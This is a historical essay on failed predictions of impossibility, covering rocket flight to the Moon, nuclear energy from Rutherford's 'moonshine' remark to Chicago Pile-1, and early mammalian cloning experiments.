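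The Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that launched the Apollo crews, weighed about 2,900 tonnes and sent about 45 tonnes towards the Moon, a ratio of roughly 64 to one. It did better than the example, despite air resistance and gravity, mainly because its two upper stages burned hydrogen, with an exhaust speed a little above 4 km/s. Only the capsule, at about five tonnes, came back to Earth. Two choices limited the fuel needed for the return trip. The ship that would take the crew home stayed in orbit round the Moon while a smaller craft made the landing, and a heat shield let the capsule slow down in the Earth's atmosphere instead of burning an enormous amount of fuel.

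### Large numbers from small pessimisms

Because the rocket equation is exponential, a few pessimistic assumptions can produce an absurd total even when the arithmetic is correct. In 1938, after Orson Welles's radio play about invaders from Mars had frightened some of its listeners, the news agency Science Service tried to reassure them. According to Carter, it argued that even leaving Mars would take more fuel than a rocket could theoretically carry. Escaping Mars requires a speed of about 5 km/s. At an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, a rocket needs a mass ratio of 5.3, which a single stage can achieve. At 2 km/s, it needs a ratio of about 12, which requires two stages.

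The best-known case of this kind is J. W. Campbell of the University of Alberta, who published a paper on rocket flight to the Moon in 1941. The figure usually attributed to him, a million tons at launch for each pound of payload on the round trip, comes from Clarke's retelling. Clarke accepted the mathematics but blamed the result on a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that most of the fuel went into counteracting gravity. Because Clarke was an opponent, the figure still needs checking against Campbell's paper.

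If the summary is fair, though, the error is easy to understand. A million tons per pound is a mass ratio of about two billion. At an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, a rocket with that ratio could change its speed by a total of about 64 km/s, more than three times what Apollo needed. A slow climb could account for a good part of the excess, because a rocket loses nearly 600 metres per second for every minute its engine spends just holding it up. Ten such minutes multiply the launch mass by seven. The Saturn V weighed about a quarter of a ton at launch for each pound of capsule that came home.

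Other people using the same physics came much closer. In the newspaper report *Just Moonshine* (1938), Professor A. D. Ross of the University of Western Australia describes a British plan for a 5,000-ton ship with a 20-ton cabin, driven by three successive charges of liquid oxygen and hydrogen. The planned weight was within a factor of two of the Saturn V's, and the Saturn V, which flew three decades later, also had three stages. Centauri Dreams' *Clarke* (2013) recounts that someone at a wartime radio school asked Clarke how big a Moon rocket would be. He said it would be as tall as St Paul's Cathedral, which was right to within a few feet.

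### Heat, aim and the pilot's body

Critics also raised objections about air friction and aim. In the London *Graphic* in November 1920, a Mr Morrell argued that friction with the air would make the rocket "vanish in an incandescent wisp of flame and smoke". Goddard answered that this would happen only if the rocket went at full speed through thick air. It would stay below 2,000 feet per second for the first twenty miles, where air pressure falls to one per cent of its sea-level value, and would reach the 6.4 miles per second that worried Morrell only above 700 miles. Morrell also doubted that anyone could hit a moving Moon from a moving Earth. Goddard replied that astronomers knew both motions well enough to predict eclipses years ahead, and that the rocket could correct its course with sideways thrusts, guided by light-sensitive cells.

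After the war, the British astronomer J. G. Porter raised the aiming problem again. He accepted that the idea of space travel was "sound enough" but, *Time* magazine reported, thought the engineers had overlooked basic difficulties that any stargazer could see. The Apollo crews did have to correct their course in flight, much as Goddard had suggested.

T. O'Conor Sloane, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Amazing Stories*, argued that the acceleration needed to reach escape speed would crush the pilot. He published many stories about interplanetary travel while telling his readers that it would never happen. Carter considers Sloane's objection much more plausible than the *Times* editorial's reasoning, and says that high-altitude test flights and centrifuge experiments answered it in the late 1950s.

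Sloane would certainly have been right about a gun. Verne's fictional cannon was 900 feet long, and a shell that reached escape speed in that distance would accelerate at about 23,000 times the force of gravity. A rocket accelerating at a steady three times gravity can reach the same speed in a little over six minutes. Nobody in 1929 could be sure how well a pilot would tolerate that, so Sloane had some excuse for doubt. But he had no evidence that it would be fatal, and he was still repeating the argument in 1935.

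### Woolley in 1936 and Bush in 1945

In 1936 the astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed P. E. Cleator's *Rockets Through Space*, the first English book on spaceflight, for *Nature*. Cleator had founded the British Interplanetary Society. In the passage that Arsov reprints from Clarke, Woolley wrote that the difficulties of spaceflight were so fundamental that he had to dismiss the idea as "essentially impracticable". Cleator had asked his readers to remember that people once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible too. Woolley answered that such an analogy may mislead, and that he believed this one did.

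He was right that an analogy with aeroplanes can't show that a rocket will work, just as Newcomb was right in 1901 to refuse to infer anything from past wonders, but both were wrong about the machines. The analogy can't show that a rocket won't work either, and the passage doesn't identify any of the fundamental difficulties. *Nature*'s reviewer had been more careful in 1924 with Hermann Oberth, the Romanian-born physicist whose book on space rockets had appeared the year before. The reviewer would not rule out Oberth's scheme coming about "before the human race becomes extinct".

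Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War, was a much better-informed sceptic. In December 1945, little more than a year after V-2 rockets with a range of 200 miles first hit London, he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket able to deliver an atomic bomb precisely onto a city was "impossible for many years". He said nobody in the world knew how to build one, and he was confident that nobody would do so "for a very long period of time". Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had expressed similar views in the House of Lords in May 1945.

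The Soviet Union tested a missile of intercontinental range in August 1957, less than twelve years later. Bush was probably right that nobody in 1945 knew how to build such a missile. His prediction of a long delay is harder to judge because "a very long period" is vague, but few of the senators can have taken it to mean twelve years. Bush had specified a precise missile, but a miss of a few miles mattered much less once engineers could put a hydrogen bomb on a rocket. The most questionable part of his testimony was his advice that Americans should leave such rockets out of their thinking.

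### Lee de Forest changes his mind

The clearest prediction that a crewed flight to the Moon was impossible came very late, in February 1957. Lee de Forest, who had invented the vacuum tube that made radio broadcasting practical, made it in an interview with the Voice of America, the US government's overseas broadcaster. Snopes' *Did the 'Father of Radio' Say Man Would Never Reach the Moon?* (2019) reproduces the Associated Press report. De Forest described putting a man in a multi-stage rocket, sending him to the Moon, perhaps landing him there and bringing him back. He called this a wild dream worthy of Jules Verne and said such a voyage would never happen, "regardless of all future scientific advances".

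De Forest's prediction was much stronger than anything Newcomb wrote, because Newcomb left room for new discoveries and de Forest explicitly ruled them out. He had said much the same in *Popular Mechanics* five years earlier. In the published report of the interview, he gave no technical reason, only the remark that man is "inherently an earthly creature". But in the same interview he correctly predicted an artificial satellite that year and television across the oceans within ten years.

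Some lists date the Moon quotation to 1926, which can't be right because he was talking about a satellite due "this year". The wrong date may come from another quotation attributed to him, about television's poor commercial prospects, which such lists usually date to 1926.

By January 1960, less than three years after the interview, de Forest had publicly abandoned his "never". In that time the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and hit the Moon with a probe. Gizmodo's *The Father of Radio's Stunningly Accurate 1960 Vision of the Year 2000* reprints parts of an article he wrote for the Sunday supplement *American Weekly*, in which he predicted that by 2000 "we will have landed on the moon and established a base there". He died in 1961, eight years before the first crewed landing, and no base had been built by 2000.

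### "Utter bilge" and the price of Apollo

Woolley returned to the subject in the first days of 1956, when he flew from Sydney to London to become Astronomer Royal. *The Spectator*'s columnist Pharos (1956) reported that Woolley had called all the talk of interplanetary travel "utter bilge" and "rather rot", and Pharos wanted to give him a medal for it. Clarke's shorter version is "Space travel is utter bilge", and he treated it as the 1936 opinion, unchanged after twenty years.

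The longer versions of Woolley's remark are mainly about money. Watson, in *Reaching for the Stars*, quotes him as saying "I don't think anybody will ever put up enough money". Woolley then asked what good it would do, and said that spending the same sum on first-class astronomical equipment would teach us much more about the universe. Mike Dworetsky of University College London, in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, quotes a further sentence: "To go to the Moon would cost as much as a major war." Dworetsky adds that Woolley knew about the plans for small satellites, so the launch of Sputnik the next year did not refute him, although newspapers treated it as if it had.

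Woolley's remark was a very good estimate of cost. NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost about $25.4 billion. The Korean War, the most recent major war when he spoke, cost the United States about $30 billion in military spending, according to the Congressional Research Service. Apollo therefore cost about five-sixths as much as the war in the dollars of the time, or roughly two-thirds as much after adjusting for consumer price inflation between the early 1950s and the mid-1960s.

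The enthusiasts' cost estimates were far worse. The British plan that Ross described in 1938 had an estimated cost of £20 million, or about $100 million at the exchange rate of the time. The post-war engineers whom Porter was answering asked for $4 billion and an all-out effort like the one that produced the atomic bomb. Clarke later admitted that he and the other promoters of spaceflight had underestimated the cost, and said they would have been "completely discouraged" if they had known in the 1930s that it would run to billions of dollars.

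Woolley's forecast was wrong about funding. He thought nobody would pay for a flight to the Moon, but five years later President Kennedy asked Congress to. Dworetsky says Woolley's only failure of vision was to discount the chance that a great power would spend so much simply to raise its prestige in the Cold War. That is fair to Woolley's 1956 forecast but too kind to his 1936 review, which had called the whole procedure impracticable. His third point, that telescopes would have been a better use of the money, is a judgement about value, and the Moon landings did not settle it. Some scientists who had no doubt that rockets worked agreed with him on this. The physicist Lee DuBridge, president of Caltech, welcomed uncrewed satellites, but in a speech that *Time* described as a dose of "anti-poppycock", he criticised loose talk of space travel.

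Lists of bad predictions often quote another Astronomer Royal, Sir Harold Spencer Jones, as saying "Space travel is bunk" two weeks before Sputnik. Today in Science History's *Sir Harold Spencer Jones Quotes* gives the line in that form, without a source. But Spencer Jones was no longer Astronomer Royal when Sputnik was launched in October 1957. *The Spectator* was already calling Woolley the new Astronomer Royal in January 1956. Dworetsky concludes that the line is a garbled version of Woolley's remark, with the wrong man, year and word, and this seems the most likely explanation. Spencer Jones could have said something similar in retirement, but nobody has produced a record of it.

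### The people who judged correctly

Goddard, Oberth and Esnault-Pelterie all worked from the mechanics of the rocket and concluded that it could leave the Earth, but their claims differed. Goddard's treatise discussed an uncrewed rocket and never mentioned passengers. When more than a hundred people volunteered to ride in it, he told audiences that it was far too early to talk about humans in space. Oberth went further in 1923 and described liquid-fuelled rockets with human crews, although his work was entirely theoretical.

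The rocket pioneers' hardware gave outsiders little reason to believe them. Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March 1926, the year of Bickerton's paper. According to Goddard's 1936 report, it travelled 184 feet in two and a half seconds. By 1935 one of his rockets had exceeded 700 miles an hour. In October 1942 a V-2 rose to 60 miles. Much of the difference was due to money. Clarke, quoted by Carter, put the grant behind all of Goddard's early work at about $11,000 and German spending on the V-2 research station at Peenemünde at £35 million. A sceptic in 1926 who extrapolated from what a lone professor could build would have expected a very long wait, and could not have known that an army would take over the work.

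People who believed spaceflight was possible were not especially good at predicting when it would happen. Novae Terrae, a British science-fiction fan magazine of the 1930s, collected forecasts of the first Moon flight that ranged from 1942 to never. In a novel he wrote in 1947, Clarke correctly dated the first probe to reach the Moon to 1959. He placed the first crewed satellite in 1970 and the first landing in 1978, both nine years late. He recalled that most people at the time thought his dates wildly optimistic.

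Some correct forecasts also rested on poor reasons. In *Flight to the Moon*, a 1928 newspaper article, a man who had studied the mechanics for fifteen years described turning the rocket round near the Moon and firing its engine to slow the descent, which is how the Apollo lander came down. But he also argued that mankind had performed miracles in his lifetime, so nobody should dare to call this one impossible, and by the same reasoning he expected Mars and Venus to be almost as easy to reach. *Rocket to Moon Forecast* (1949) reports that the Rev. R. C. Wood, a Congregational minister and amateur astronomer in Hertford, expected the Americans to send a rocket to the Moon and back within ten years. A Soviet rocket reached the Moon in 1959, but it did not return, and it ran on kerosene, whereas Wood had based his confidence on atomic energy.

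## Energy from the atomic nucleus, 1928 to 1945

The leading sceptics about nuclear energy were also the leading specialists, unlike Simon Newcomb, who had never built a wing, and A. W. Bickerton, who was a retired chemist when he wrote about rockets. Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus, Albert Einstein derived the equation for the energy it holds, and Robert Millikan won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the charge of the electron. Between 1928 and 1934 all three dismissed the idea that anyone would get useful power from atoms, but a reactor was running in Chicago in December 1942.

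None of these experts doubted that the energy was there. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde had found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Their finding showed that the energy existed, but not how to release it on demand, since radium gives off its heat over thousands of years and nobody could speed up the process.

### Millikan's peanut vendor

In *Available Energy*, an address to the Society of Chemical Industry in New York, Millikan (1928) combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with the precise atomic masses Francis Aston had measured at Cambridge. A nuclear change releases energy only if the products weigh less than the ingredients. Millikan calculated that no element with an atomic weight below about 100 can release energy by emitting an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), as radium does. Such elements make up more than 99 per cent of all matter. He said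 energy from the few heavy radioactive elements might at most "keep the corner peanut and popcorn man going" in the larger towns.

Millikan then considered building heavier atoms from lighter ones. Turning the hydrogen in the oceans into helium would supply practically unlimited energy, but he thought this could happen only in the cold of interstellar space. His evidence was cosmic rays, which he took to be the "birth-cries" of new atoms. He had calculated how strongly water should absorb the rays emitted when helium, oxygen and silicon formed, and his figures of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04 per metre were close to the measured 0.35, 0.08 and 0.04. He said this left no doubt in his mind, but the match was a coincidence. Cosmic rays are mostly fast protons, and hydrogen turns into helium in the hot centres of stars, as the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had suggested in 1920.

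Millikan's most quoted line, that there is "not even a remote likelihood" of ever tapping this source, was about this second process, now called fusion. GreenBiz's *Quote for Sept. 23, 2010* (2010) gives a shorter version, that there is no likelihood man can ever tap "the power of the atom", and dates it 1923, the year of Millikan's Nobel Prize. The hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that his actual statement was wrong, although fusion power stations have been much harder to build.

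Millikan was right about splitting atoms as far as he went, but he wrongly treated the loss of an alpha particle as the only way a heavy atom could break up. Aston's masses also implied that a heavy nucleus broken in half would release far more energy, which Millikan did not consider. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery, adds that he was too quick to dismiss the heavy elements as rare, since one per cent of the Earth's minable crust is still a great deal of material.

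### What Rutherford called moonshine

Rutherford made his remark in Leicester on 11 September 1933, while reviewing 25 years of work on the nucleus for the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Newspapers reported his words differently. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints the fullest report, from *The Times*. In that report, Rutherford says that a proton fired at an atom might release much more energy than it brought, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy "in this way". He called the method "very poor and inefficient" and said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine".

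The *New York Times* version of Rutherford's warning, which Badash and colleagues quote, limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal *Nature*, reduced the warning to one sentence about "the merest moonshine". In Rutherford's native New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *SPLITTING OF THE ATOM* (1933) reported that experiments had "proved" the hopes to be moonshine. Today in Science History credits *The Times* with another wording, in which the energy is "a very poor kind of thing".

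These differences affect the score, because the American qualifications make the remark a claim about 1933, which was true. Without them, it is a prediction of impossibility that was proved false within ten years. Newcomb had also limited himself to known means, but he was still wrong, because the Wrights built their machine from things already on sale. By contrast, nobody in 1933 could have built a reactor from what physicists then knew.

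Rutherford was talking about a method his laboratory had made famous the year before. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used high voltage to speed up protons and fire them at lithium, and some lithium nuclei split into two helium nuclei. The New York Times' *ATOM TORN APART, YIELDING 60% MORE ENERGY THAN USED* (1932) also reported in its headline that they succeeded only once in ten million tries.

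The gain from a single hit was far greater than 60 per cent. A proton with less than 1 million electron volts (MeV) of energy released about 17 MeV. But in a 1936 lecture, Rutherford put the success rate at only about one proton in a hundred million. If each proton carries 1 MeV, the experimenter puts in 100 million MeV to get 17 MeV back, or about one part in six million. A nucleus is tens of thousands of times narrower than its atom, and it repels protons because both have a positive charge. Nearly every proton therefore loses its energy to the surrounding electrons and stops before it reaches a nucleus.

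The Associated Press found several American scientists who agreed with Rutherford, among them the physicist I. I. Rabi. Ernest Lawrence, who was building ever larger accelerators at Berkeley, replied that getting energy from the nucleus was "purely a matter of marksmanship". But nobody can aim a proton at one nucleus, and Lawrence's bigger machines never produced more energy than they used, so Rutherford was right about the method they were both discussing.

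Einstein made the same point at a press conference in Pittsburgh on 28 December 1934, a few hours before he lectured on the equivalence of mass and energy. Topper and Vincent (2007), in *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence*, quote him from the *Literary Digest* of two weeks later. He said he was no prophet but felt "absolutely (or at least nearly) sure" that nobody would be able to convert matter into energy for practical purposes. He compared the attempt to "shooting birds in the dark" in a country with few birds. The comparison fairly describes proton bombardment, but it could not support a forecast that covered every possible method.

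### Szilard's chain reaction

All these arguments rested on the assumption that the experimenter had to spend energy on every particle fired at a nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the moonshine remark and was annoyed by it. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a short history from the US Department of Energy, reports that he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a London street that same September. If some element released more than one neutron whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could produce the neutrons it needed to keep going.

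James Chadwick discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. They also lose hardly any energy to electrons, and can travel through solid matter until they hit a nucleus.

Badash and colleagues give a different order of events, in which Szilard first took Rutherford a scheme for a chain reaction using charged particles. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely either step worked, and Szilard told a friend he had been thrown out of Rutherford's office. Szilard may have thought of the neutron version only afterwards. He applied for a patent on it in the spring of 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

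Szilard had the principle of a chain reaction but did not know which element would sustain one. He wrongly suspected beryllium, then indium. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, about a week after two chemists in Berlin had produced the first evidence of fission in uranium, the element he needed. Wilbur Wright had also become discouraged, about two years before he flew.

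### Fission and the arithmetic of neutrons

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934 and thought they were making new elements heavier than uranium. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann studied the products, and in December 1938 they found that one they had taken for radium was barium, which has little more than half the mass of uranium. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the neutron makes the uranium nucleus wobble and stretch like a drop of liquid until it breaks in two. Frisch named this process *fission*. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, whereas the most energetic chemical reactions release a few electron volts per molecule.

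Uranium fission was still not enough for a source of power. In February 1939 the magazine *Science News Letter* reported that producing the neutron that split the nucleus took more energy than the fission released. Rutherford had raised the same objection about lithium. Getting power from fission depended on whether the splitting nucleus also released neutrons, and on how many of them split another nucleus.

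If 1,000 nuclei split and each fission causes an average of *k* more, the number of nuclei splitting after *n* steps is 1,000 × *kⁿ*. The value of *k* is smaller than the number of neutrons each fission releases, because some neutrons always escape through the surface and other atoms absorb some.

| *k* | Fissions at step 10 | Fissions at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 | 5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
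| 1.1 | 2,594 | about 117,000 |
| 2 | about 1 million | about 1,000,000,000,000,000,000 |

If each fission released one neutron, *k* would always be below 1 because some neutrons are lost, and every chain would die out. Uranium releases about 2.5 neutrons per fission, so a chain continues if at least 40 per cent of them cause another fission. Once *k* reaches 1, the energy used to produce the first neutron is irrelevant, and Rutherford's calculation no longer applies.

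In a recording on Web of Stories, Edward Teller recalls Szilard explaining this doubling to him in Washington at the end of January 1939. Teller says fifty steps would be enough to explode most of a lump of uranium. A kilogram needs about eighty, but each step in a bomb takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the difference hardly matters.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Fermi, who had escaped from Fascist Italy to Columbia University, also saw that fission might release neutrons. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the subject secret from Germany, and asked Rabi to put this to Fermi. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he and Rabi then went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they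 might die of it.

The figure rests on the memory of Szilard, who was arguing against Fermi. It looks like a reasonable forecast for early February 1939, before anyone had measured the neutrons. Fermi was an expert on how neutrons behave and knew the many ways they could be lost. He changed his mind about secrecy as soon as the first results came in, and by April teams in Paris and New York had reported averages of between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. He and Szilard had disagreed less about the odds than about how to act on them. Szilard said later that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

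Even after those measurements, the numbers were too close to settle whether a chain reaction was possible. In a talk in January 1954, Fermi recalled that a slightly higher or lower probability could have made "all the difference between possibility and impossibility". He and his colleagues built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them much better at splitting uranium. The team had to find suppliers who could make both materials far purer than usual. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, one of these piles sustained a chain reaction, with a *k* of about 1.0006.

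The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, initially produced half a watt. A strict scorer could say that this was hardly a "source of power", and that Rutherford's prediction stood until 1954, when a Soviet reactor began to supply electricity to a public grid. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had already refuted Einstein's doubt that nuclear energy could be used for "practical purposes".

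### Bohr's factory and the size of a bomb

Ordinary uranium can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had brought the news of fission to America, suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, a lighter variety that makes up 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. The rest, uranium-238, mostly absorbs neutrons without sustaining the chain reaction. The two are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than one per cent, so separating them is extremely laborious.

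On 16 April 1939, in Princeton, Bohr told a group of colleagues that a bomb was out of the question because it would take "the entire efforts of a country". He accepted the physics, and two weeks later he told the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. His objection was about cost, and like Woolley in his remark about the price of a Moon flight, he did not foresee that a government would pay. The United States did build the factories, and the whole bomb project cost about $2 billion, less than one per cent of what the country spent on the war. Bohr overestimated the burden, but he was right that a bomb would take industry on a national scale.

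How much separation a bomb needed depended on its *critical mass*, the smallest lump in which a chain reaction can sustain itself. Neutrons are released throughout a lump and escape through its surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of them escapes. Newcomb had used the same relation between surface and volume to argue against large aeroplanes. In 1939 most physicists who thought about it expected the critical mass to be in tons. That August, Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted mainly by Szilard, which warned that a bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port but could well be too heavy for an aircraft. Einstein had only just learned from Szilard that a chain reaction was possible.

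British advisers were close to dropping the subject. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe in a bomb, and neither did Frederick Lindemann, who as Lord Cherwell would later doubt long-range rockets too. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated the critical mass for pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, which nobody had done properly. They concluded that a few kilograms would make a bomb. About 700 kilograms of ordinary uranium contain five kilograms of uranium-235, so a bomb that needed five tonnes would have required 700 tonnes of ordinary uranium. Separation was still very difficult, but on this estimate one large plant might separate enough uranium-235 during the war.

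Their estimate of the critical mass, about 600 grams, was much too low. The real figure for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is around 50 kilograms, and the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Even so, their estimate was much closer than earlier guesses of tons, and Badash and colleagues credit the calculation with reviving the British work and encouraging a faltering American project.

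### Rutherford in private

The historian John G. Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew more than he admitted. In a passage that *Advent calendar #23* quotes, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford's later public dismissals were "a quite deliberate policy" to disguise and postpone the prospect of a terrible new weapon.

Around 1930, at a Royal Society party, Rutherford took aside Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and told him that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to Britain's defence. Hankey took him seriously and confirmed the story decades later. Rutherford had also said publicly in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace.

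Rutherford was probably not hiding a belief that atomic energy was feasible. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons had opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. Fission later provided that way. *Nature* printed the lecture, so anyone could read it, including Germans. He could also be as dismissive in private as he was in public. In 1922 he told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He also complained about Szilard's first scheme to the next person he met in the corridor.

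Rutherford probably meant what he said about accelerators and was more open-minded about neutrons, both in public and in private. The popular quotation leaves out his view on neutrons, which explains the difference without assuming a hidden policy.

Frisch also argued from the age of the planet in early 1939, when a colleague suggested a chain reaction to him. Uranium deposits had not blown up, he reasoned, so there must be too few neutrons to sustain one. Evidence that a chain reaction was possible was already in the ground, but French scientists did not discover it until 1972. Uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon had run as a natural reactor some two billion years ago, when it was richer in uranium-235.

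### Could anyone have given good odds before 1938?

Physicists had most of the necessary ideas by the mid-1930s. Szilard had described a neutron chain reaction, and so had the Soviet theorist Lev Landau, who said in 1934 that if someone found a neutron reaction that released further neutrons, "one is all set". The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print the same year that Fermi's neutrons might be breaking uranium into several large pieces. Nobody followed up her suggestion, and she didn't test it herself.

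Chance also played a part in the delay. In a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, a physicist explains that Fermi covered his uranium with a thin sheet to block the ordinary alpha particles, and the sheet stopped the fission fragments as well. In Zurich, Paul Scherrer detected the fragments from thorium but concluded that his counter was faulty. If Fermi had left out the sheet or Scherrer had trusted his counter, physicists would have known about fission several years earlier.

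The optimists were not much better informed than the sceptics. Badash and colleagues found that the optimists' hopes all rested on making known processes more efficient, which would never have worked. Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin was trying to speed up particles with lightning on a Swiss mountain. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected success eventually, but only after people had travelled to the Moon. The mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky made perhaps the most sensible forecast in 1922, that atomic energy was inevitable and might come soon or in a century.

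A careful physicist in 1936 could therefore have said with great confidence that proton beams would never yield more energy than they consumed, and that a neutron chain reaction would work if a suitable element existed. No theory of the time predicted how many neutrons a uranium nucleus would release on breaking, since hardly anyone imagined that it could break. Any probability for that step would have been a guess from a wide range, and nobody knew enough to be "nearly sure," as Einstein said he was. Bohr said in 1936 that useful nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. He had good grounds for saying so about the reactions he knew, but he could infer very little from them about reactions still undiscovered.

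Uranium releases an average of two and a half neutrons per fission, but the number could easily have been smaller. Victor Weisskopf, one of the physicists Szilard wrote to in 1939, remembered that many of his colleagues hoped it would be too low for a chain reaction. If it had been one, Fermi's pile would not have worked, and few people today would remember that Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine."

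## Cloning a mammal, 1984 to 1998

The best-known prediction that cloning was impossible came from a good laboratory experiment. In *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development*, McGrath and Solter (1984) reported moving nuclei between mouse embryos at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. They concluded that "the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible" (quoted in Philippidis, *"Eureka Moment" Helped Researchers Make History 20 Years Ago*). The word "simple" leaves some room for a more elaborate procedure, but "biologically" makes this a claim about nature rather than technique. They had tested only mice, but the claim covered all mammals, a group of more than five thousand species.

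### Nuclear transfer in frogs

In nuclear transfer, an experimenter replaces the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all its genes, with the nucleus of another cell. If the egg develops, the animal is a genetic copy of the nucleus donor, except for a few dozen genes outside the nucleus that come from the egg. The German embryologist Hans Spemann proposed this "fantastical" experiment in 1938 (Travis 1997, *A Fantastical Experiment*). He wanted to know whether a cell loses or permanently disables some of its genes when it specialises as skin, nerve or gut. If it does, nobody could ever grow a whole animal from an adult cell.

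Cloning experiments with frogs were encouraging but inconclusive. In the early 1960s John Gurdon grew adult frogs from the nuclei of tadpole gut cells, though very few of the transfers succeeded. In 1975 he and his colleagues used skin cells from adult frogs and got swimming tadpoles, but none became frogs. Either adult nuclei had changed permanently or the transfer was damaging them. *The Science of Animal Cloning*, Rossant's paper for the American commission that considered human cloning in 1997, favours the second explanation. A frog's egg begins dividing so soon that a nucleus from a slow-dividing adult cell has only about an hour to copy its DNA and adapt to the egg. A mouse egg takes about a day to complete its first division, so biologists hoped that mice would be easier to clone.

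### Three mice from Geneva

In 1981 Karl Illmensee of the University of Geneva and Peter Hoppe of the Jackson Laboratory in Maine reported that they had cloned mice. They replaced the nuclei of fertilised mouse eggs with nuclei taken from a *blastocyst*, an embryo a few days old and shaped like a hollow ball. The nuclei came from its inner cell mass, the clump of cells that forms the animal. According to *Karl Oskar Illmensee (1939–)*, a biographical article from Arizona State University, 179 eggs yielded three live mice. First and Prather note in a review of the field that nuclei from the blastocyst's outer layer produced no live mice.

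Other laboratories could not repeat the result. In January 1983 a member of Illmensee's group accused him of falsifying data. Reviews at Geneva and the Jackson Laboratory found no definitive evidence of fraud. A panel of outside experts accepted his account but criticised his records and asked him to repeat some of the work with collaborators from abroad. The repeat experiments, published in 1989 and 1990, produced no live births. *Between mice and sheep*, a 2019 history of the Edinburgh laboratories, describes the claim as "later dismissed as fraudulent", a stronger conclusion than any of the inquiries reached.

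### What McGrath and Solter found

Earlier experimenters had pushed a fine pipette through the egg's outer membrane, and the egg often fell apart. McGrath and Solter drew out the nucleus inside a small bag of membrane without piercing the egg. They then fused the bag with another egg, using an inactivated virus that makes membranes merge.

They first tested the method on *pronuclei*, the two half-sized nuclei from the egg and sperm in a newly fertilised egg. They swapped these between embryos from mice with different coat colours. Ten of the 69 transfers (14 per cent) produced young with the donor's colouring, and five of the 34 control embryos (15 per cent) produced young, so the surgery evidently did little harm.

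They then used nuclei from older and older embryos and counted how many eggs reached the morula, a solid ball of cells, or the blastocyst, the next stage. The percentages come from their later review, McGrath and Solter (1986), *Nucleocytoplasmic interactions in the mouse embryo*.

| Source of the nucleus | Eggs reaching morula or blastocyst |
|---|---|
| One-cell embryo (pronuclei) | 95% |
| Two-cell embryo | 19% |
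| Four-cell embryo | none |
| Eight-cell embryo | none |
| Inner cell mass | none |

Illmensee and Hoppe had reported success with the type of nucleus in the last row. McGrath and Solter attributed their own results to a "rapid loss of totipotency", the nucleus's ability to give rise to a whole animal. If a mouse nucleus has lost that ability by the four-cell stage, on the second day of life, nobody could hope to clone an adult.

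The table would fit equally well if the nuclei were sound but the emptied eggs could no longer reset them. Susan Kelly had already published some evidence for this in 1975. She showed that a single cell from an eight-cell mouse embryo, which cannot develop alone, can develop when combined with other embryonic cells. Rossant points out that the failures therefore had to come from something other than irreversible change in the genes.

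McGrath and Solter soon began to doubt their procedure. In their 1986 review they wrote that they had inserted the nuclei during the second half of the egg's first cell cycle, perhaps too late for signals that the egg gives off only briefly when development starts. So they put nuclei from embryos of eight to sixteen cells into unfertilised eggs within three hours of triggering development. Of 198 eggs, 112 never divided and 61 divided only once, but 3 per cent reached the eight-cell stage or beyond. They warned that they had not confirmed where the survivors' nuclei came from. Even so, they had moved from calling cloning biologically impossible to discussing how to raise the success rate.

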